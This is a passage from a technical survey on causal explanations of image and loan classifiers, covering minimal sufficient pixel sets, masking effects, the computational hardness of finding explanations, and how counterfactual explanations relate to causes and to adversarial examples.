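With thousands of pixels, there are far too many sets of pixels to test, and most tests use an image unlike any in the classifier's training data. These problems affect explanations that intervene directly on the input, which need no access to the network's hidden units. Photographs for image classifiers are often 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, compared with 784 for a handwritten digit.

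### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

In the two-layer causal model that Chockler and colleagues use, each pixel either keeps its value or takes a masking value. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the image, and $x_S$ the image in which we keep the pixels in a set $S$ and mask all the others. The set $S$ is a sufficient explanation of the label if

$$f(x_S) = f(x), \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_T) \neq f(x)\ \text{ for every strict subset } T \text{ of } S.$$

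Kelly and Chockler (2025) add two more kinds of explanation in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels such that masking only those pixels changes the label. A complete explanation is a minimal set of pixels such that keeping only those pixels preserves the label and masking only those pixels changes it.

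The unit that outputs 1 when $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$ can serve as a classifier for three-pixel images. Suppose all three pixels are 1, so the sum is 1.05 and the output is 1, and suppose masking a pixel sets it to 0. If we keep only $A$, the sum is 1.15 and the output stays 1. If we mask only $A$, the sum is −0.10 and the output becomes 0. So $\{A\}$ is a complete explanation, and by the same reasoning so is $\{B\}$.

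Keeping more of the original input can lose the label again. With both $A$ and $C$, the sum is only 0.10, so the output is 0. Kelly and Chockler found the same effect in a photograph of a ladybug. A small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, to give the label "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

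These definitions also leave out the classifier's confidence. ResNet50 labelled another photograph "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.60, but its confidence on the sufficient explanation was only 0.04, which is enough to keep the label if every other label scores lower. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a 1-complete explanation as a complete explanation that gives the classifier the same confidence as the original image. For the wash basin, this took 82% of the image. A smaller complete explanation gave a confidence of 0.76, and the extra pixels lowered it to 0.60.

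### Why the smallest set is hard to find

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and therefore $2^{50{,}176}$ sets of pixels, or about $10^{15{,}104}$. About $2 \times 10^{13}$ of these sets contain exactly three pixels, and testing all of those at a thousand images per second would take about 670 years.

An algorithm might find the smallest sufficient set without trying every set. Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied when this is possible in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They used a strict version of sufficiency, in which the label must stay the same whatever values the other inputs take. Finding the smallest set is easy for a single unit. Suppose the example unit's inputs are all 1. If we fix none of them, the sum can fall as low as −1.05, when $A = 0$, $B = 0$ and $C = 1$. Fixing $A$ at 1 raises this minimum by 1.15, fixing $B$ raises it by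 0.95, and fixing $C$ doesn't change it. If we fix the inputs in order of these gains, largest first, the minimum passes the threshold after $A$ and $B$, so $\{A, B\}$ is the smallest set.

For ReLU networks with hidden layers, Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question instantly, and researchers believe it is harder than NP. Even checking one proposed set is hard, because a computer has to confirm that no values of the other inputs would change the output. Finding the smallest set is still NP-complete for decision diagrams, which include decision trees, so turning the network into a tree would not remove the difficulty.

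With a fixed mask, checking whether a set preserves the label takes only one run of the network. But Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that finding the smallest such set is still NP-complete. For $n$ inputs and any $\varepsilon > 0$, even finding a set guaranteed to be at most $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ times as large as the smallest is NP-hard. With 50,176 pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 17,000. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) had already proved a similar limit for sets that preserve the label with a given probability when random values fill the other inputs. These results concern the hardest networks and inputs, so they don't show how hard the problem is for a typical photograph.

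It is easier to find which inputs matter on average than which ones matter for a single image. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) traced this to what happens when we fix one more input and fill in the rest at random. For a single image, the chance that the output stays the same can fall, but they proved that the average chance never does. In the example unit, if all inputs are 1 and we fix only $A$, the output stays 1 for three of the four ways to fill in $B$ and $C$. If we also fix $C$, it stays 1 for only one of the two ways to fill in $B$. Averaged over all eight combinations of input values, however, fixing $C$ as well as $A$ raises the chance from 62.5% to 75%. Because the average never falls when we fix another input, a computer can start with every input fixed and release them one by one until releasing any other would take the average below a chosen threshold.

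This average version is less useful for photographs because it selects the same pixel positions for every image, although a ladybug can be anywhere in the picture. For neural networks, the fast algorithm also takes the values of the unselected pixels from a fixed dataset. Few photographs have exactly the same colours at even a handful of positions, so once we fix the selected pixels, usually only the original image matches, and its label is trivially the same.

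### How an approximate search works

Chockler and colleagues' program, ReX, looks for a small sufficient set but does not guarantee that it is minimal. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on the possible combinations of masked and visible rectangles. If one rectangle alone preserves the label, its responsibility is 1. If two are needed together, each has a responsibility of 1/2. ReX then divides each responsible rectangle in the same way, keeping visible any other rectangle needed with it. It stops when a rectangle contains fewer than ten pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.

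ReX repeats this process with 20 random divisions and ranks the pixels by their average responsibility. It then restores pixels to a fully masked image, highest-ranked first, until the classifier gives the original label. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, and an image takes about six seconds on ResNet50.

The final set preserves the label, because the last step checks this, but it may include unnecessary pixels. ReX also relies on important pixels being in important rectangles, so it could overlook pixels that matter only in scattered combinations. Chockler and colleagues report that they did not encounter this problem in practice, but it would be hard to notice because nobody knows the smallest set for a real photograph.

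### Single pixels rarely matter alone

Changing one pixel of a photograph rarely changes its label. If a cause had to be something without which the effect would not have happened, usually no single pixel would be a cause of the label. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which allows a cause to be a set of variables. A set is a cause if changing all its variables together would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values, and no smaller subset would do. A pixel can therefore be part of a cause, and if the smallest sufficient set that includes it has 2,000 members, its responsibility is 1/2,000.

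Chockler and Halpern also distinguish causes from explanations, using an election in which one vote is enough to win. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ all vote for the candidate, the cause of the victory is all three votes together, because the candidate loses only if all three change. But $A$'s vote alone explains the victory, since it is enough whatever the others do. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might its tail and hind paws. In one photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate sets of pixels that were each enough for the label. Someone who saw only one of these sets might wrongly conclude that masking it would change the label.

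Chockler and colleagues prove that a sufficient explanation is equivalent to an actual cause, as long as the fully masked image has a different label. However, it is a cause of the masked image's label, since that image lacks the label "starfish" because the pixels in the explanation are missing. To find a cause of the photograph's own label, we have to start from the photograph and mask pixels until the label changes, which gives a necessary explanation.

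### The mask changes the answer

For the example unit with all inputs at 1, a mask of 0 gives two sufficient explanations, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. With a mask of 1, masking changes nothing, so the empty set is sufficient. If the output must stay the same for any values of the other inputs, the only minimal sufficient set is $\{A, B\}$.

An empty explanation could also occur in medicine. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that can label a brain scan "no tumour". If it also gives this label to a blank scan, the definition returns the empty set. A useful explanation would have to cover all the likely places for a tumour. Chockler and Halpern suggest a net of pixels that could not belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than the width of the smallest tumour. Existing tools cannot produce such an explanation because they start by ranking the pixels, and there is no obvious ranking when something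 is absent.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur measured the effect of the mask on a classifier of handwritten digits. They used three existing methods to find sets of pixels, then checked how often each set preserved the label when they made small changes to the other pixels chosen to mislead the classifier, replaced those pixels with random values, or turned them black. The numbers in the table are percentages.

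| Method | Pixels kept | Label preserved: small changes | Random values | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 16.1 |
| SIS | 2.4 | 98.1 | 90.7 | 46.1 |
| Gradient search | 40.4 | 97.6 | 94.1 | 16.7 |

The sets failed most often when the mask was black, even though black seems the most natural mask for these images, which already have black borders. The high scores for small changes are weak evidence that the sets are sufficient, because such changes leave the rest of the digit visible.

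Kelly and Chockler let the mask vary, even to another photograph, and define explanations that must work under several masks. If a set must work for all possible values of the other pixels, the requirement is the same as for the PI-explanations that Shi and colleagues computed from their circuit. A set that works under several masks contains one that works under a single mask, although Kelly and Chockler state the reverse. In the example unit, $\{A, B\}$ works for all values of $C$ and contains $\{A\}$, which works when the mask is 0. Requiring more masks can therefore make explanations larger but not smaller. Kelly and Chockler's experiments used only a mask of zero.

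### Masked images are unlike photographs

A photograph with 96% of its pixels blanked out is outside the classifier's training distribution. If the blanking changes the classifier's label, the cause may be the missing object or the strange appearance of the image.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how large this effect can be. ResNet50 correctly labelled 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task, so the original network's accuracy fell mostly because it had not been trained on such images.

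They turned this into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") for methods that rank pixels by importance. For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and the test images with the average colour, trained five new networks, and measured how far accuracy fell. If a ranking is good, removing its top pixels should cause a large fall. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Only certain methods that combine many noisy estimates did clearly better.

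Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters using artificial data in which only four of 16 features contained information about the answer. They deliberately ranked those four last, the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all 12 useless features.

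However, ROAR tests retrained networks, not the network being explained. If the original network relies on a ladybug's spots, a new network trained without the spots may learn to use the legs, and its accuracy may hardly fall even though the ranking was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test uses different networks and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone. ROAR therefore measures the information in the images more directly than it measures what a particular network uses.

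*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10 photographs. For three methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Two methods that produce smooth importance maps scored best, and smoothing another method's map raised its score to a similar level. The ROAR score may therefore depend partly on how smooth the map is.

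Bassan, Eliav and Gur take a different approach and train the network itself on masked images. Their network outputs a label and a set of pixels, and during training it also processes the image with all the other pixels masked. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the three terms penalise wrong labels, masked images that get a different label, and large sets. For handwritten digits, the average set contained 0.65% of the pixels when random values replaced the others, and 23.7% when the others were black. The sets preserved the label for 99.1% and 96.5% of the images.

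This makes masked images familiar to the network, but it cannot explain a network already trained in the ordinary way. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7 percentage points, though accuracy on digits rose slightly in two of the three versions. Because the same network chooses the pixels and labels the masked image, training could also teach it to signal the label through its choice of pixels. The chosen set would then be sufficient without showing what the network first relied on.

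### Are pixels causally independent?

The causal model has no arrows between pixels, so it treats them as what Chockler and Halpern call causally independent. This simplifies the search for causes, because we never have to hold some pixels fixed to keep them from changing when we change others.

Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but Chockler and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the assumption. They attribute the correlation to the object in the photograph rather than to pixels acting on one another, since covering some pixels leaves the rest unchanged.

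Chockler and Halpern are more cautious, saying that there may well be causal connections between pixels and that no current approach accounts for them. In their example, two pixels both have power, but turning on the first turns off the second. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. The first pixel made the image active, even though without power to it the second would have come on and the label would still have been "active".

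Both positions seem right, but they apply to different causal models. The connection between the two pixels arises in the device that produces the image. Once the image reaches the classifier, we can set any of its inputs without changing the others, so pixels are independent in a causal model of the network. They may still be dependent in a model of how the image would have looked if the scene or the camera had been different.

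Independence does not solve the off-distribution problem. An image showing a few per cent of a bus on a blank background is still unlike an ordinary photograph, such as one of a bus with a person in front of it.

### How large are the explanations?

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools. The other tools rank or score pixels but do not return a minimal set, so the researchers applied ReX's last step to every ranking. For six of the tools, the table shows the average size of the sufficient set for ImageNet photographs as a percentage of the image. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches.

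| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX was built to find small sets, and its sets were the smallest for all three networks. They were about five times as large for ViT as for ResNet50.

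Chockler and colleagues also compared the sets with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. On one collection of photographs, 64% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 was inside the outline, twice the share for any other tool. On another, the share was 62%, slightly below those for Grad-CAM and LIME. These figures measure plausibility more than faithfulness, because a classifier may use the background.

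In a common test called deletion, researchers mask pixels from the top of a ranking and record how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. ReX did worse than several other tools on this test. Chockler and colleagues argue that confidence should fall slowly when an image has several sufficient sets, as the starfish does, even if the ranking is right. Hooker and colleagues' results give another reason to distrust the test. If a ranking's top pixels are scattered across the image, masking them could lower confidence just by making the image look strange.

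Across three networks and three collections of photographs, Kelly and Chockler found that sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image with ReX and 14% with LIME. Sets that also matched the original confidence had to contain 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. Someone who sees only the highlighted 4% may therefore underestimate how much of the photograph affects the classifier.

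Masking a complete explanation can also show what the highlighted pixels contribute. When Kelly and Chockler masked one in a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 changed its label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. They concluded that the network uses the muzzle to tell the two apart. But the causal model has no variable for the muzzle, so that part is their interpretation of the highlighted pixels.

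## Do counterfactual explanations identify the causes of a classification?

A correct counterfactual explanation identifies at least one cause of a classification, but it may leave out others. It describes how an input would have had to differ for the classifier to give another output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. Unlike masking, which replaces parts of an input with a fixed value, a counterfactual explanation can change them to any value.

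### The nearest input with a different output

The loan example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without having to learn how the classifier works inside. Their method looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

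$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ gives the classifier's score, and $y'$ is the score we want. The squared term penalizes missing that score, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $d$ measures how far the altered input is from the original. In practice, Wachter and colleagues raise $\lambda$ and repeat the search until the score is close enough to the target.

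For the distance, they suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much people differ on that feature. A change therefore counts for less if the feature varies widely. Adding up absolute values, instead of squares, also favours solutions that change only a few features.

Suppose a lender's score is $0.02I - 0.03D$, where $I$ is income and $D$ is debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.6. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 0.3. If the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt, the distance is 15/10 = 1.5 for raising her income to £45,000 and 10/4 = 2.5 for paying off her whole debt. Mixtures of the two fall in between, so the nearest counterfactual is an income of £45,000. With $\lambda = 1$ the search would change nothing,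 because the penalty for missing the target is only 0.09. With $\lambda = 100$ it would stop at an income of £43,750, and with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ at £44,875.

The explanation depends on the distance measure as well as the classifier. If incomes varied less, with a MAD of 5, the higher income would have a distance of 3, and the explanation would be about debt instead.

Wachter and colleagues ran into this when they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search proposed impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD distance, it changed only the exam score for three white students, but both the exam score and race for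 two black students. One of the black students would have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

The network therefore used race, but the white students' explanations did not show this. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Their method treats features as independent of one another. This assumption holds for the classifier, whose inputs can be set separately, but often not in people's lives. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare counterfactual explanations with the counterfactuals used in causal inference, where researchers choose a treatment and estimate its effect on an outcome. A counterfactual explanation starts from the desired output and searches for an input that produces it. Shmueli and colleagues classify the relationship it relies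 on as correlation, because a predictive model may use features that don't cause the outcome in the world. Those features still cause the model's output.

### Causes according to Woodward and Lewis

In 2023 the philosopher Sam Baron asked whether counterfactual explanations meet an accepted definition of a cause. He used James Woodward's test, under which a variable is a direct cause of an effect if some possible intervention on that variable changes the effect while all the other variables in a chosen set stay fixed.

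The obvious alternative was David Lewis's account of causation, from which Wachter and colleagues took the idea of a closest possible world. For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if, in the closest possible world where the second does not happen, the first does not happen either. But some true counterfactuals don't describe causal relations. For example, a diamond would not have been hard if its molecules had not formed a tight lattice, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. Lewis excluded such cases by considering only distinct events and using a special measure of similarity between worlds. According to Baron, philosophers generally agree that counterexamples to Lewis's account remain, whereas Woodward designed his definition to avoid them.

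Classifiers provide another reason to prefer Woodward's definition. In the closest world where the applicant's income is not £30,000, it is perhaps £30,001, and the lender still rejects her. On a simple reading of Lewis, the rejection therefore depends on her income being below £45,000 but not on its being £30,000. Woodward's definition avoids this sensitivity to wording because it allows the variable to be set to any of its possible values.

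### Genuine causes and missing causes

Baron distinguishes basic causal certification, which guarantees that a method provides genuine information about causes, from complete causal certification, which guarantees that it never leaves out a cause.

If a counterfactual explanation changes only one feature, that feature is a cause by Woodward's definition. Most explanations change several features, and perhaps none of them would change the output alone. Baron therefore treats the changed features as a single variable, whose values are combinations of the features' values. An intervention on this variable changes the output while everything else stays fixed, so the group is a cause. Each feature in the group is then part of a cause, which Baron defines as something that is not a cause alone but is one in conjunction with other features. Since we can always group the changed features, the method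 passes basic certification.

This definition of part of a cause seems too broad. If a higher income is enough to get the loan, then a higher income together with two more pets is also enough, so pets would be part of a cause even if the classifier ignored them. The definition must also require that no smaller group of the changes would have been enough. The exact nearest counterfactual always meets this condition, because undoing a needless change would produce a nearer input with the same output. However, search algorithms may return an input that is only close to the nearest, and it may include needless changes. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a loan explanation that also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. She would think that her gender had counted against her even if it had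 no effect.

Preferring the nearest counterfactual therefore helps the method with basic certification but makes it fail complete certification. In the loan example, debt is a cause by Woodward's definition because paying it off would have changed the decision, but the explanation omits debt because the change in income is nearer.

Baron imagines a dishonest bank that designs its distance measure so that any change to race counts as further away than changes to other features. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even if an applicant of another race would have got the loan. Honest designers often forbid changes to race or age so that explanations give practical advice, but this also hides those causes from someone who wants to contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which makes omissions less likely but does not rule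 them out.

### Can we list every cause?

Baron proposes giving people a complete list of causes as well as the usual counterfactuals. The list would help them contest a decision, and the counterfactuals would help them decide what to do next. To make the list, we would divide the inputs into groups in every possible way, try every combination of values for each group while holding the other groups fixed, and record which groups can change the output. Users could search the results in a database. Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible.

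There are 203 ways to divide six inputs into groups, and about $5 \times 10^{13}$ ways to divide 20. But we need to test each possible group only once, because the other inputs keep their actual values during the test, however they are grouped. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n - 1$ groups, which is 63 for six inputs and 1,048,575 for 20.

The number of values each input can take adds to the work. If each of 20 inputs has ten possible values, then in the worst case we have to run the classifier on all $10^{20}$ combinations, which means filling in its lookup table. At a million runs per second, this would take about three million years. A cleverer algorithm might not need to try every combination, but Barceló and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks with hidden layers, it is hard to decide whether fixing a given group of inputs guarantees the label. It is therefore also hard to decide whether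 changing the remaining inputs can change the label.

A complete list is therefore realistic for a loan form with six questions and a few possible answers to each, but not for an image. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels has about $10^{236}$ groups of inputs, and a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs has about $10^{45{,}313}$.

### An equation instead of a list

An equation can replace a long list of cases. The formula $0.02I - 0.03D$ shows immediately that both income and debt matter and how much of one makes up for the other. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a satisfactory explanation always needs such an equation. They rely on Woodward's account of explanation, which requires more than his definition of a cause does. An explanation must include an at least approximately true generalisation that correctly describes how the outcome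 would change under some intervention.

In one example, a bank turns down Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. The system might have ignored any raise that left his salary below $35,000. Or perhaps $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is true in both cases, so he can't tell from it which one applies.

White and d'Avila Garcez illustrate their proposal with CLEAR, a method they helped develop. Like LIME, it fits an equation to the classifier's outputs on many altered inputs, but it also finds actual counterfactuals and checks the equation against them. In one example, a network put a person's probability of earning more than $50,000 a year at 0.26. Changing the person's marital status to married raised the network's output to 0.57. CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reported an error of 0.04.

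Where the equation is accurate, it also reduces the problem of missing causes, because it covers features that the nearest counterfactual leaves unchanged. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that an accurate equation may be too complicated for most users. They suggest giving a bank's customers only part of it, such as the features that mattered most, but customers then again have to trust someone's selection.

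### Why the nearest image is often an adversarial example

For photographs, the nearest counterfactual is often an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that people may not notice, which the classifier nevertheless mislabels. A simple linear classifier shows one way this can happen. Suppose it has 150,528 inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and labels an image "bus" if the score is positive. A photograph of a bus scores 100. We lower every input that has a positive weight by $\delta$ and raise every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. The score reaches zero when

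$$150{,}528 \times 0.1 \times \delta = 100, \qquad \delta \approx 0.0066.$$

This is less than two grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the photograph would look the same. No single input can change the score by more than 0.1, but the changes add up across so many inputs. With only 20 inputs and the same weights, the score could change by at most 2.

If we use ordinary Euclidean distance and no input is too close to either end of its range, this is the nearest image that brings the score to zero. A distance that favours changing fewer inputs would not help much. If every input is 0.5, changing 2,000 of them to 0 or 1 also brings the score to zero, and the absolute changes add up to 1,000 in both cases. The result would be a photograph of a bus with scattered specks.

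These changes still identify a cause by Woodward's definition, because changing those inputs together changes the label. A complete list of causes would be correct but no more informative. Any 2,000 inputs would form a minimal group that can bring the score to zero, so the list would contain about $10^{4{,}614}$ groups, and we would learn only that every input is part of a cause.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of accumulation explains adversarial examples in deep networks, and Freiesleben reviews the main proposals. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the networks' largely linear behaviour, but Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. If such patterns are the main cause, an adversarial example can be a faithful explanation of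 what the network responds to, even though people can't make sense of it.

### Is there a difference between the two?

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought it usually made a poor explanation. They argued that researchers had created adversarial examples using unsuitable distance measures, and that the resulting images were slightly outside the space of real images, so they did not represent a possible world.

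Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, rejected both reasons. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible change but explains nothing. Adversarial images also work after someone prints and photographs them, so they are possible in the real world. Browne and Swift concluded that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in what the inputs mean to people. A person understands a change in income, but not a change in the redness of one pixel. They suggested that counterfactuals about hidden units could explain image classifiers if researchers could find out what those units represent.

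Freiesleben replies that a perfect classifier, which always gives the correct label, has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts must differ. If a 3 is altered until it looks like a 9, the classifier labels it 9, and the altered image is a counterfactual. It isn't an adversarial example, because those must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may have the right label or the wrong one. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual must be as near as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough.

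He also explains why a search for the nearest image so often finds one that the classifier misclassifies. The training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those with different labels are far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

Freiesleben seems right about the definitions, and his loan example also counts against Browne and Swift. An applicant who falsely reports two more pets to get a loan has produced an adversarial example by changing a feature that everyone understands. However, misclassification depends on the correct label, which is not a fact about the network. For someone who wants to know what causes the classifier's output, an adversarial counterfactual is as true as any other, and a bank would want to know that reporting more pets can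 change its classifier's decision.

The methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples also overlap. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods of each kind are equivalent, and proved limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

### Keeping the image realistic

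The usual remedy is to allow only realistic images. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images and the label changes when the score $f$ falls below zero, the problem becomes

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to}\quad f(x') < 0 \ \text{ and }\ x' \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Nobody has a definition of $\mathcal{M}$, so researchers use a generative model trained on many images in its place. Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image by removing it in small steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes two such methods. DiME uses the classifier to steer the removal of noise towards the new label, while ACE starts with an adversarial change and uses the diffusion model to make it more meaningful. If a classifier labels a photograph "blond", such a method might darken the hair.

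*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) mainly objects that a realistic image can still be adversarial. A classifier's score may have small local irregularities even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change tends to exploit them. Bender and colleagues therefore guide the search with a smoother copy of the classifier, and stop only when the original classifier's score has crossed the threshold. They report that the resulting counterfactuals helped them correct a model's reliance on spurious correlations and improve its accuracy.

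Smoothing favours changes that affect the classifier over a wide range of images. This is useful for repairing the classifier, but the smoothed search may miss the cause of a particular photograph's label if that cause was a local irregularity.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes three conditions for a faithful counterfactual: the image must be realistic, similar realistic images must get the same new label, and the change must point straight across the classifier's decision boundary. The invisible change to the bus photograph meets the third condition, because it changes each input in proportion to its weight. That condition alone therefore cannot exclude adversarial examples.

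The paper also scores counterfactuals by the share that change the label given by a retrained copy of the classifier. But a quirk of the original network can cause its output and have no effect on the copy. Adversarial examples can transfer from one network to another, so a high score doesn't rule them out either.

### Which model does the explanation describe?

A generative model's own assumptions can also affect the explanation. Suppose most of the blond people in its training photographs are women. When it darkens someone's hair, it might also make the face look more masculine, even if the classifier responds only to hair. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations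 with Diffusion Models*, note that existing diffusion methods depend on external classifiers that must work reliably on noisy images. If such a classifier is a third model, rather than the one we want to explain, its mistakes can affect the result too.

Kelly and colleagues avoid generative models. For a brain scan that a classifier labels "no tumour", they find the most similar scan that it labels "tumour" and use ReX to find the pixels that are sufficient for that label. They then place a small rectangle on the original scan where those pixels are centred, and move the values inside it step by step towards values found among those pixels. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle. Finally, they can smooth the rectangle's edges. They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that classifiers had labelled negative. The method changed the classifiers' predictions, and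 its altered images stayed closer to the originals than those made by generative methods.

The resulting patch need not look like a real tumour, because Kelly and colleagues want to audit the classifier, and an auditor should know if a patch that no doctor would call a tumour changes the label. But their claim that each change comes from evidence the classifier used is only partly right. The method takes the brightness values from the other scan and sorts them, which discards their arrangement, although that arrangement may be what made the classifier detect a tumour. The classifier also doesn't determine the rectangle's shape or starting size.

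*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates counterfactuals without using a classifier. From images of patients and healthy people, the method learns which factors the groups share and which are specific to each, then swaps the specific ones. He and Gori present it as less sensitive to a classifier's biases. This may be an advantage for studying a disease, but someone who wants to explain a classifier needs to see its biases, and a counterfactual made without the classifier cannot identify what caused the classifier's output.

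### Backtracking counterfactuals

Another way to keep a counterfactual realistic is to consider how the input came about. A backtracking counterfactual changes the outside conditions that led to the input. Unlike an intervention, it keeps every causal rule, so the new values arise in the usual way.

Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, write the input as $x = F(u)$, where $u$ contains the outside conditions and $F$ the causal rules that produce the features. Their method, BRACE, minimises

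$$d_X(x, x') + \lambda\, d_U(u, u')$$

among inputs $x' = F(u')$ that get the desired label. If $\lambda$ is zero, only the distance between inputs counts, as in Wachter and colleagues' method. If $\lambda$ is very large, only the distance between outside conditions counts, as in an earlier method called deep backtracking.

BRACE was tested on German loan data. In the causal model, gender and age affect the size of the loan, which affects how long the borrower takes to repay it. A classifier had labelled a 24-year-old woman high-risk, and each method was used to look for a way to get her labelled low-risk.

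| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Payment per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, $\lambda = 1.2$ | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Deep backtracking | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

Fatemi and colleagues consider BRACE's advice more practical than a shorter loan of the same size, because her monthly payment rises by 25% instead of 46%. Deep backtracking does even better by that measure, but she would have to wait three years.

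These explanations are more realistic partly because they combine a causal model of the classifier with a causal model of the world. The applicant cannot tell from the deep backtracking result whether the classifier uses her age directly or whether a change in age only helps by changing the size of the loan. The nearest input is less useful as advice but clearer about the classifier, because it shows that a shorter repayment period alone would have changed the decision.

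BRACE also requires a causal model of the features with no hidden common causes, and Fatemi and colleagues tested it only with a simple classifier, not a deep network. For photographs, some methods search over the internal variables of an invertible generative model, which takes the place of $F$. But a generative model learns which images are likely, and its variables need not correspond to the causes of a real image, such as a tumour or the scanner's settings.

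## Can concepts replace pixels as the causal variables?

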